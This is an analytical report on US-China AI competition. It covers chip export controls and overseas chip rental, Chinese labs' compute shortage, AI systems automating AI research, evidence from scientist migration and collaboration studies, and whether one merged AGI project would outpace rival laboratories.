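Renting chips abroad had probably become more important to Chinese companies than buying them. The Biden administration announced worldwide licensing for advanced chips in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it, so data centres in Singapore and elsewhere could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese companies. On 16 November 2026 the United States issued its rule on overseas data centres to stop this. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following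 year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to Chinese customers had been $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, a rate of less than $10 billion a year. The forecast is only a rough guide to what Chinese companies rented, since the same data centres have other customers.

Some chips also reached China illegally. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology. Smuggling and renting make estimates of China's computing power uncertain, including the one-sixteenth figure.

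### What Chinese laboratories say they lack

Leading figures at Chinese laboratories mostly blame a shortage of chips for holding them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less computing power for training. Lin Junyang, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demands took up most of the company's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. This shortage of computing power for research gets worse as a company's models become more popular. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned around the same time that the gap with the United States might be widening, a remark quoted in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

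These people have reasons to emphasise chips, since a shortage is a flattering explanation for being behind and complaining about it may persuade Beijing to allow more imports. But the spending figures support their claim. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, about 14 times as much as MiniMax ($141 million) and Zhipu ($216 million) together spent over slightly later 12-month periods. Alibaba and ByteDance have far more money than either, but comparable figures for them are not public.

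Chinese laboratories also want more people. Semafor reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek planned to at least double every department. This would make little sense if each new employee needed a fixed number of chips and DeepSeek expected to get no more, so the plan suggests that DeepSeek thinks researchers can partly make up for the chip shortage, or that it expects the shortage to ease.

China's actual lag is shorter than the model predicts for most values of σ. The predictions assume that neither country learns from the other, that the return to research is 1 and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. With the effort levels in the table, Chinese algorithms would then be about five months behind with perfect substitution, 14 months at σ = 1, 23 months at σ = 0.5 and 30 months with fixed proportions. Estimates from December 2026 put Chinese models six or seven months behind.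 Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American papers and models, so the short lag does not show that researchers are good substitutes for chips. If σ is 1 or less, that learning must shorten the lag by many months.

### Did scarcity make Chinese methods more efficient?

Many people argue that export controls backfired by forcing Chinese researchers to become more efficient. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, cites a Brookings commentary that makes this argument. It is plausible, because a team with too little memory has good reason to invent a method like GRPO, while a company with spare chips might not bother. Large training runs also make failure expensive, so rich laboratories may prefer proven methods.

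The usual example is DeepSeek-R1, which Epoch AI estimates took about a tenth as much computing power to train as OpenAI's o1. The number for o1 is a guess, since OpenAI has not published one. The comparison also ignores that DeepSeek's base model came out seven months after GPT-4o, which Epoch AI assumes was the base model for o1. The compute needed for a given ability falls by an estimated factor of about three to ten each year, so ordinary progress over those seven months would account for a factor of two to four. DeepSeek also had o1's example to follow.

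Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with few chips innovate faster overall. The transformer, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of computing power. Well-known Chinese successes are also a biased sample, because laboratories that had few chips and discovered nothing attract no attention.

If Chinese companies had learned to manage with fewer experiments because compute was scarce, we would expect them to spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu found that this share was 23 per cent at MiniMax, more than twice OpenAI's, but only 12 per cent at Zhipu. With three companies and wide margins of error, this is weak evidence either way. But both Chinese companies still spent most of their research computing budget on something other than training the models they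 released.

Some of what people call efficiency comes from accepting lower accuracy. BOFIT notes that Chinese developers have relaxed some accuracy requirements to make their models faster and cheaper. That can be good business, but it differs from getting the same ability with less computing power.

The shortage of computing power probably changed what Chinese researchers worked on, but it is much less clear that it led them to discover more than they would have with better chips. The methods that Chinese laboratories publish also help American ones.

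### When AI does the research

AI systems do a growing share of the work that researchers used to do. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent in March. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic measured the share itself, using its own models as raters, so the figures are better evidence of a rapid rise than of the exact level. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

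The two findings are compatible. If Claude took over 26 per cent of what people had been doing, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). With compute fixed, σ equal to 1 and a weight of one-third on labour, research effort would rise by only 11 per cent. Under the same assumptions, AI would have to take over seven-eighths of the work to double research effort. Some of the work Claude leads may also be extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do, so the time saved could be even smaller.

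AI could still accelerate progress if each improvement helped to produce a larger one. Better algorithms make better models, which then help researchers find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply the return to research, about 1, by the increase in research productivity from each one-point rise on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They then multiply the result by the number of points models gain when algorithms improve, which they put at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency. Progress keeps accelerating if the product exceeds 1, which happens if each point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

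Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point added 9 per cent to productivity. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the benefit, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point is growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period, but poor evidence about the latest models.

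Forecasts for fully automated AI research depend heavily on how much compute limits progress. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, returns that high would make progress ten times faster within about 18 months. But Ho and Whitfill also show that giving compute a two-thirds weight cuts the returns by two-thirds, to about 0.4 to 0.6, and the acceleration dies out. Better algorithms could ease the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs, but not if experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

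Automation also changes what a country gains from having many researchers. Suppose the United States has 10,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 16,000 more, while China has 12,000 and can run only 1,000 more. China would have a fifth more human researchers but half as much total research labour. Chinese laboratories would also find it harder to spare chips for automated researchers, because they need the same chips for experiments and customers. American companies are already diverting chips to automated work. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

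People who can do what AI cannot may become more valuable for a time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so those that still need people hold back the rest. Choosing which experiment to run next has been one of those tasks. But in an Anthropic test of such choices, Claude Mythos Preview chose better than the human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. If that result holds in everyday research, even the most experienced recruits could become much less of an advantage, and whoever has the most chips could benefit.

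## What does research lose or gain when scientists move or are cut off?

Scientists tend to do less influential work when they lose foreign colleagues or access to foreign findings, and more influential work when they move to places with better colleagues and equipment. The national effect isn't just the sum of these individual effects, because newcomers can also draw other people into a field or take jobs that local researchers would have had. A move can also increase the world's research while leaving the scientist's former country worse off.

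Most of the good evidence on this question comes from chemistry, mathematics and medicine. None of the studies described here isolates AI, so they are a better guide to how these effects work than to how large they would be in AI.

### Losing collaborators

In August 2018 the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. The investigations known by July 2021 involved 214 scientists, and about 90 per cent of the cases concerned China. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied what happened to the far larger number of American life scientists who had worked with people in China. They compared 35,140 senior scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors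 were all in other countries.

Jia and colleagues needed the second group for comparison because recent papers have had less time to collect citations, so citation counts fall towards the end of the data for everyone. After 2018, average citations to a year's papers fell by 62 per cent among scientists with Chinese partners and by 58 per cent among the others. The first group therefore kept 38 per cent of its earlier citations, about 9 per cent less than the 42 per cent that might have been expected from the second group's decline. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. After adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues estimated a loss of about 10 per cent of citations and little change in the number of papers.

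The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the investigations. They did follow the same trend before 2018, and the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. But most of the later data come from the pandemic years, when China closed its borders, which could have hurt the same scientists. Losses were larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, which suggests that the investigations contributed. Losses were also larger in fields with more US-Chinese collaboration, but either the investigations or the border closure could explain that. The study also doesn't show whether the papers got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite them.

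The harm went well beyond the people under investigation. Scientists at universities with publicly known cases did no worse than those elsewhere, which suggests that much of the harm came from scientists' caution. Of the 12 scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed, two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of those two had nearly closed a laboratory. Others no longer started projects with Chinese partners. They lost access to equipment in China and a way of recruiting good students, and some had to change research topics.

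Chinese scientists lost about as much per person. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, compared Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans but not Europeans with those who had done the reverse. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6 per cent relative to the second's, and its number of papers in leading journals fell by about 9 per cent. The first group found other co-authors, but they were weaker on average. The losses were greatest for the most accomplished researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. These estimates cover the combined effect of all the American restrictions of 2018, including the NIH investigations, not just the China Initiative prosecutions.

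Aghion and colleagues estimate that when Chinese researchers lost an American co-author, their output fell by about four times the American's equal share of a paper. For a paper with four authors, that is about one whole paper, as if it would not have existed without the American. Extending this to the whole country, they calculate that without such losses Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. The same calculation gives a loss of only 4 per cent of all Chinese papers. These national figures are rough, since they apply a result from closely connected researchers to everyone who lost an American partner. Aghion and colleagues also acknowledge that a similar study, by Li and Wang, found a considerably smaller effect.

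The restrictions therefore seem to have hurt both countries, and it is hard to say which lost more. In the fields where American scientists with Chinese partners suffered most, total output grew more slowly in both countries than in 48 other countries. A given loss among these scientists went with a larger slowdown in China than in the United States. Aghion and colleagues count 146,000 Chinese researchers who worked with Americans in 2018 and 99,000 Americans who worked with Chinese researchers, so equal losses per person would make China's total loss about 50% larger than America's. But this estimate leaves out the people who never came to America because of the tensions.

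*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs that researchers had posted online to measure what American science lost. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15 per cent less likely than other students to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. In both cases they more often chose another English-speaking country. The pattern also held for ethnically Chinese students from outside China, who would have felt less pull from better universities there. This suggests that hostility in the United States deterred them. Ethnically Chinese scientists already in America also published 2 to 6 per cent less than similar colleagues.

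### Losing access to new findings

Scientists who are cut off can lose access to other scientists' discoveries as well as their co-authors. The First World War was an extreme case of lost access. Journals from enemy countries arrived very late, conferences collapsed, and the Allies continued to boycott German and Austrian scientists after the fighting ended. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations to recent work from home.

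Scientists more likely cited fewer new enemy papers because they didn't know about them than because they read them and refused to cite them out of patriotism. Citations to enemy papers from before the war did not fall in the same way.

To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in fields that had relied on foreign discoveries with those in fields that had relied on domestic ones. American biochemists, for example, had depended on the best work from the other side, while American biologists had depended more on work by Americans. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30 per cent fewer papers in leading journals, relative to the biologists. Fields that had relied on foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

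The very best research mattered most. Reliance on the top 1 per cent of foreign papers led to losses at least twice as large as reliance on the top 3 per cent. More productive scientists also lost far more papers than less productive ones. So a country could have access to nearly all foreign research and still suffer if it missed the few results that everyone else was building on.

Recent US-Chinese tensions had a much milder effect, because Chinese scientists could still download American papers. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016 the share of references in Chinese papers to recent American work fell by 10 to 12 per cent, compared with references to British work. American scientists did not cite Chinese work less. Yet Chinese scientists who had relied heavily on American research published about as many papers as those who had relied on British research.

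This is compatible with the losses that Aghion and colleagues found. Flynn and colleagues studied people who read American papers, not people who wrote papers with Americans, and they counted papers without adjusting for quality. Chinese scientists may have kept using American work when they had no good alternative and cited it less when they did, a choice that scientists didn't have in 1914.

### Do newcomers add to a field or crowd it?

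Two famous migrations seem to support opposite answers. The first began in April 1933, when the Nazi government dismissed Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Of 535 chemists teaching at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares patents by American inventors in the émigrés' fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists, and finds that patenting rose by 31 per cent more in the émigrés' fields.

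A simple comparison could mislead if the émigrés had moved into fields that were about to boom in America. Moser and colleagues therefore used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, which nobody had chosen with American prospects in mind. The estimated effect rose to 71 per cent. They suggest it rose because the émigrés had been pushed towards less promising fields, partly by some American employers' refusal to hire Jews. The estimate shrinks when they account for each field's earlier trend, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

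Moser and colleagues found that the growth came from new inventors, most of whom had never patented in any of the fields studied. Americans already in those fields did not become more productive, and the émigrés' own inventions were too few to explain the rise. Only 13 émigrés held American patents, 157 in all, in a data set of nearly 1.4 million. People who worked with the émigrés also became active inventors, especially after 1940, and so did the people who worked with those collaborators.

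The second migration followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, when more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians went abroad. Soviet mathematics had developed separately for decades and was strong in areas such as differential equations but weak in statistics. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, uses this difference to compare Americans who worked on Soviet specialities with those in subjects the newcomers knew little about.

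The quarter of American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics published about 4,010 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, compared with the 5,060 or so expected from their earlier record. Many moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing, and the group became less likely to write highly cited papers. The Soviet émigrés were excellent and wrote about 370 papers a year in the United States, but the country's annual total was 9,245, slightly below the 9,482 that Borjas and Doran would have expected without the migration. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

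American universities had hardly any new jobs for émigré Soviet mathematicians. In the departments that did most of the best research, the number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates fell from 3,740 to 3,613 in the early 1990s. When a university hired a leading Soviet mathematician, a younger American often had to go somewhere else. Chemistry was different because companies could hire more chemists when they saw a profitable new line of research, and one inventor's patent didn't leave fewer for others.

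Borjas and Doran leave open the possibility that American mathematics gained from the émigrés' arrival. Citations to American work rose slightly overall, though not by enough to rule out chance, and the émigrés' students published more than other students at the same universities. But students of the Americans who had lost ground published less, and these students were far more numerous. Paper counts also can't show whether the theorems the émigrés proved were worth more than the ones displaced Americans would otherwise have proved.

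### When the world gains and a country loses

National output is the research done in a country, and world output is the research done in all countries. When a scientist moves, the two can change in opposite directions. Suppose a mathematician would write two papers a year at home and five abroad. If she leaves, her home country loses two papers a year and the world gains three. But if she takes the job of someone who would have written four papers a year and who now leaves research, the world loses one paper a year overall.

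A scientist's home country may benefit from her work abroad even if she never returns, because its researchers can read what she publishes. If she would have written two papers at home but writes five abroad, they gain at least as much as they lost when she left, provided they can use at least two-fifths of the value of her work there. If she joins a company that publishes nothing, they gain almost nothing from her work there, however productive she becomes.

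The best evidence on how much a move can raise a scientist's output comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students that measures talent before university quality can affect it. According to a 2021 summary for the IMF by three of the researchers who studied the contest, participants born in low-income countries later published 34 per cent fewer mathematics papers than equally talented participants from high-income countries, and received 56 per cent fewer citations. That is a large waste of ability, though some of the gap may come from people who chose better-paid careers outside research.

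In *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (2023), Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues studied where olympiad participants moved. Those who went to the United States became up to six times as productive as those who migrated to other countries, even after the researchers accounted for their talent as teenagers. The headline of *Skilled Migrants to the U.S. Are Up To Six Times More Productive* (2021), a summary by the Washington think tank ITIF, instead compares them with people who stayed at home.

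"Up to six times" is the top of a range, and moving to America may not account for all of the difference. Two people with the same olympiad score at 17 may differ a good deal in ability by 22, and leading American universities try to admit the stronger one. The students most determined to do research may also try hardest to get there. The comparison is good evidence that location matters, but it doesn't justify expecting a sixfold gain from moving a randomly chosen mathematician.

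Many talented students want to study abroad but can't. The Cato Institute's research brief *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* reports that 66 per cent of olympiad participants from developing countries hoped to study in the United States and 25 per cent did. It estimates that paying for such students to study abroad could raise the worldwide scientific output of future groups of talented people by 42 per cent. The Soviet case suggests the gain could be smaller if the number of good research posts stayed the same.

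Restricting skilled immigration can move work abroad. When the United States cut the number of H-1B work visas in 2004, companies that depended on them increased employment at their foreign offices by 27 per cent more than companies that depended on them less, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) estimated that American multinationals hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa the government refused. The most international companies hired 0.9, which suggests that they moved most of the affected jobs abroad.

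The other 0.6 did not necessarily become jobs for Americans, because a company might have left a post empty or dropped a project, and the person refused a visa might have joined a foreign rival. An AI company worried about protecting its secrets might prefer to expand in London or Canada rather than Beijing, so the United States could lose the researcher without China gaining one.

Returning scientists can also add to world output by spreading knowledge. When a scientist goes home, the laboratory they leave loses their work, but their former colleagues still know its methods, and their new colleagues now learn those methods too. A returnee can therefore help the world's research even if they publish less than before, provided that their new colleagues learn enough from them.

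In a 2023 study in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found that early-career scientists recruited from abroad by China's Young Thousand Talents programme published more than similar scientists who had stayed overseas. The gain came mostly in papers on which the returnee was the last author, usually the head of the laboratory. Shi and colleagues attributed it to more funding and larger teams. Scientists who had never left China may have published less as a result, if the returnees' money and students would otherwise have gone to them.

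### Does it help to be near other researchers?

Inventors crowd into a few expensive cities, which suggests that they benefit from being close together. The economist Enrico Moretti tested this in a 2021 study of American patents. He began with Rochester, New York, where digital photography ruined Kodak and the city's high-technology workforce shrank by about half. Inventors in Rochester who had nothing to do with Kodak or photography became about a fifth less productive than inventors in other cities.

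Moretti also followed inventors who moved. Their output rose with the number of inventors in their field in the new city, with an elasticity of about 0.07, so a cluster twice as large made each inventor nearly 5 per cent more productive. He calculated that spreading America's inventors evenly across its cities would reduce the country's patents by about 11 per cent, because large cities would lose more than small ones gained.

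Productivity in Rochester fell by much more than the 5 per cent or so which that elasticity predicts when a cluster halves in size. Kodak's fall probably hurt the city in other ways besides shrinking the cluster, for instance by driving away suppliers and the companies that employed its best inventors. The evidence from people who moved is a better guide to the ordinary effect of having more colleagues nearby.

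Physical closeness may matter less than working with someone. Borjas and Doran describe research by Fabian Waldinger on the star scientists who left Germany in the Nazi period. Their doctoral students did worse afterwards, but their department colleagues did not. Borjas and Doran also describe a study by Pierre Azoulay and others, which found that when a star scientist died, the star's co-authors became much less productive. A large cluster may therefore help mainly by making it easier to find the right collaborator or employer.

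By Moretti's estimate, the loss from dividing researchers between countries would be modest. If everyone in a field worked in one city and half moved to another, each person's output would fall by about 5 per cent. That is a rough guide for AI at best, because Moretti studied patents, and moving half the researchers to China could also separate them from the computers they need.

### What carries over to AI

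AI researchers post new papers online before any journal has reviewed them, and people in Beijing can read one the day it appears in California. Access to published work has not broken down as it did in 1914. The difficulty now is picking out the few papers that matter among thousands, a point Iaria and colleagues make about modern science in general. Good colleagues help with that, which is one reason losing them could hurt research even when every paper is free.

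Unpublished methods are more like the journals that never arrived during the First World War. If OpenAI finds a better way to train models and keeps it secret, Chinese researchers are cut off from the kind of leading research that mattered most in 1914, and so are researchers at Google and Stanford. The wartime evidence therefore applies more to the harm from company secrecy than to the harm from the US-Chinese border, although the border adds to that harm when people who know the secrets cannot cross it. Rivals can at least study a closed laboratory's products, which biochemists in 1914 could not do.

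The 10 per cent loss among American life scientists is probably most relevant to AI professors, who also rely on Chinese students and co-authors, and some of whom depend on government grants. Staff at frontier companies seldom write papers with people in China and don't need NIH grants, so an investigation of that kind would affect them less. Visa problems could still deprive these companies of recruits.

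Newcomers to a frontier laboratory compete for scarce computing power. A rich company, unlike a mathematics department, can create as many posts as it likes, but two researchers can't use the same chips at the same time. Newcomers who bring no new chips still add something, but they leave less computing power for everyone else.

In the model of research described earlier, a researcher's location could matter a lot. On the same rough figures for the two countries, a researcher in the United States has about 19 times as much computing power to work with as one in China (16 × 1.2). With σ = 1 and a weight of two-thirds on computing power, one more researcher would then add about seven times as much research effort in the United States as in China (19.2^(2/3) ≈ 7). By this estimate, a move from California to Beijing would slow the world's research even though it would help China. If researchers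 could replace chips perfectly, the move would not change the world total.

That calculation treats all researchers as interchangeable, which is least accurate for the senior people Chinese companies most want. In a laboratory with 500 researchers, one more ordinary recruit raises effort by about 0.07 per cent. If a returnee who knows which experiments have already failed made everyone's work 1 per cent more effective, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would help as much as hiring about 15 ordinary recruits. Such knowledge is most valuable where there are too few chips to repeat experiments that failed elsewhere.

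The knowledge scientists bring with them goes out of date. Chemists who emigrated from Germany influenced American invention for decades, partly through their students and the people those students worked with. In AI, a method that gives a company an advantage in January may be common knowledge by the end of the year. A returnee's secrets can therefore help only for a short time, but their judgement about what to try next may last longer. The slower benefits of migration, such as training a new generation, would matter much less if AGI arrived within a few years than if it took twenty.

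## Is one large effort faster than several rival ones?

One large effort is probably faster when progress needs a bigger training run, and several laboratories are probably faster when nobody knows which method will work. But several laboratories lose most of their advantage if they try the same thing or hide their results from one another, and the leading American companies do a good deal of both. Companies that fear falling behind their rivals also spend more and hesitate less, so a merged project could waste less effort and still move more slowly.

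### What a merger gains and loses

Until April 2023, Google had two AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, each with its own staff and model projects. Google merged them five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, arguing that a single team with all of Google's computing power would progress faster. A merged laboratory can do a larger training run than either half could alone, and it can train one base model instead of two similar ones. It can also avoid repeating failed experiments, since everyone can see the results. That saving could be large, because laboratories use most of their research compute on experiments and on models they never release.

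Separate laboratories offer some protection against a shared mistake. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a growing compute budget between model size and training text, and it strongly favoured larger models. Other companies followed the rule, and DeepMind trained a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher. In March 2022 a DeepMind team that had redone the experiments showed that the rule was wrong. Its Chinchilla model, a quarter the size of Gopher and trained on nearly five times as much text, performed better for the same computing power. The mistake lasted two years even with several laboratories in the field. It might have lasted longer in a single project whose managers had committed to the rule, although a well-run project could have asked a second team to check it.

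Rivals also make it harder for managers to withhold a result. Google announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public until competition from ChatGPT forced the company to release a chatbot.

However, a single project does not have to bet on one method. The Manhattan Project tried several ways of enriching uranium and also made plutonium. When its simpler bomb design proved unsuitable for plutonium in 1944, it could turn to a harder one that a small group had been working on. Managers under pressure to finish quickly may still choose to narrow the range of methods.

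### Four small laboratories against one

A simple model shows when splitting resources helps. Suppose a laboratory with resources R makes a breakthrough at a rate proportional to R^β. Doubling its resources then less than doubles its chance of success each month if β is below 1, and more than doubles that chance if β is above 1.

Four independent laboratories with a quarter of the resources each have a combined rate of

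4 × (R/4)^β = 4^(1−β) × R^β.

At β = 0.5, the four laboratories are twice as fast as one large laboratory, and at β = 1.2 they are about 0.76 times as fast. If the large laboratory would need 24 months on average, the four would need 12 months in the first case and about 32 in the second.

This result depends on the four laboratories being independent. If all four run the same experiments in the same order, they succeed or fail together, so the group is no faster than one of its members. At β = 0.5, that is half the speed of the large laboratory. Real laboratories duplicate only part of one another's work. If the four are worth m independent ones, their combined speed is m × 4^(−β) times that of the large laboratory, so at β = 0.5 they are faster only if m is greater than 2.

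Sharing matters when progress takes many steps, but makes no difference if a single breakthrough ends the search. Suppose AGI needs ten discoveries, each building on the last. If the laboratories publish each discovery immediately, all four start work on the next together. If they keep them secret, each laboratory has to make all ten itself, and the quickest finishes only about 30 per cent sooner than an average laboratory would. The table gives the speed of the four small laboratories, with the large one set to 1.

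| Four laboratories, ten discoveries needed | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different experiments, all results shared | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Different experiments, all results secret | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Same experiments | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Secrecy therefore turns a twofold advantage into a disadvantage, even where small laboratories use their resources better.

Trying different approaches also protects against a dead end. If everyone follows one approach, and it has a 50 per cent chance of never working, that is also the chance that nobody succeeds. With four unrelated approaches at the same odds, the chance that all of them fail is about 6 per cent. The drawback is that laboratories on the wrong approaches contribute only the knowledge that those approaches failed.

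Nobody has measured β for AI laboratories. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, which corresponds to β = 0.5. β probably depends on the laboratories' size. A laboratory too small for a frontier training run gains a lot by merging with another, while two laboratories that can each already do one gain less.

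If one large effort is faster, China has more reason than the United States to concentrate its research. If the estimated 16-fold American advantage in computing power compares national totals, a merger of all the leading Chinese laboratories would have about a third as much computing power as the average of the five main American companies. Yet China has dozens of developers. They often publish their papers and model weights, which reduces the disadvantage of being scattered and puts them nearer the top row of the table than the more secretive American companies.

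### Research on variety and team size

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied when scientists might do better by sharing less. In simulations he published in 2007 and 2010, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods without knowing which is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method has done better so far and reports the results to colleagues. When everyone hears from everyone, the whole community can drop the better method after a run of bad luck, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the error. When each scientist hears from only a few others, the community takes longer to agree but is right more often.

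Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected that bacteria caused them, but most researchers lost interest after a 1954 study of more than 1,000 stomach samples found none. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and showed that bacteria cause most ulcers.

Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reported in 2017 that limited sharing helps only when the problem is hard, for instance when the two methods are nearly equal or there is little evidence. AI research has both easy and hard problems. A laboratory can compare two training settings in days, so secrecy about them mostly wastes time. Finding out whether larger language models can reach AGI may take years and hundreds of billions of dollars, and an early consensus on that question could be harmful. Zollman also found that stubborn scientists protect a community from early consensus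 much as poor communication does. Sceptics of language models, such as Song-Chun Zhu, may be useful in that way even if they are wrong.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) looked at the size of teams, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They gave each work a disruption score:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later works that cite it but none of its sources, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its sources. A paper with a = 60, b = 20 and c = 20 scores 0.4. A high score suggests that the work replaced what came before, and a low one that it developed existing ideas. Small teams scored higher and large teams lower, a pattern that mostly held when the same people worked in teams of different sizes.

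The score is a rough measure, partly because a paper that cites many sources is more likely to be cited alongside one of them. It also describes teams, not companies. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, but they worked at Google and could use its chips. A large organisation can therefore have small teams, if its managers let them work on things outside the main plan.

### Do AI laboratories try different approaches?

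The leading laboratories in both countries use much the same basic design. They train a large transformer on text and other data, then refine it with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both short of chips, developed similar reasoning models at the same time, so each used some of its chips to make the same discovery.

Laboratories differ more in the details. DeepSeek, for example, had a particular need to save memory and developed a reinforcement-learning method that uses less of it. A few groups, including Zhu's institute in Beijing, reject the common design altogether. Yann LeCun does too, and in 2025 he left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to build systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. However, nearly all the computing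 power goes into one approach.

Rival laboratories tend to try similar methods because investors prefer what has already worked and staff who change employers take their habits with them. Chief executives also get less blame for a failure if their competitors fail too. National rivalry adds less variety than one might hope, because a Chinese laboratory with few chips can avoid some experiments by using methods that Americans have already shown to work.

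In the model above, with β = 0.5, the five American companies would have to be equivalent to at least 2.2 independent laboratories to match a merged one, even if they shared everything. It is not obvious that they are, since they use the same design and hide many of their results.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended, as the first of its 32 proposals, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which would require suppliers to fill those orders first. All 12 commissioners approved the report.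 But the recommendation does not mention merging the companies. Without a merger, the programme would have added money and priority to several rival efforts, whereas the original Manhattan Project put one organisation in charge.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that Washington would be asking around 2026 or 2027 whether it needed such a project. Officials have since compared other kinds of work to the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which links AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories. The government says it matches the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to a Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories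 87 and companies only 19. The projects apply AI to subjects such as nuclear power and new materials. Genesis is therefore a dispersed programme for using AI in science rather than a concentrated effort to build AGI.

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compares this to 1942, when Roosevelt gave the army responsibility for the bomb. But the article describes a transfer of authority within the government and doesn't mention pooling laboratories or chips. The US-China Commission's attention has also shifted. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* lists no AGI programme among the commission's priorities for the following year, though one recommendation on AI and other technologies is in a classified annex. News coverage of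 the commission's 2026 report, such as UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, is about chips.

Adam Tooze argues in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, that comparing AI research to the Manhattan Project is misleading. The Manhattan Project was a model of government-run science, whereas businessmen now lead AI research and pay for it with company profits and, increasingly, money from Wall Street. To turn this research into a single state project, a government would have to take over or buy out some of the world's most valuable companies.

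### How much faster would one American project be?

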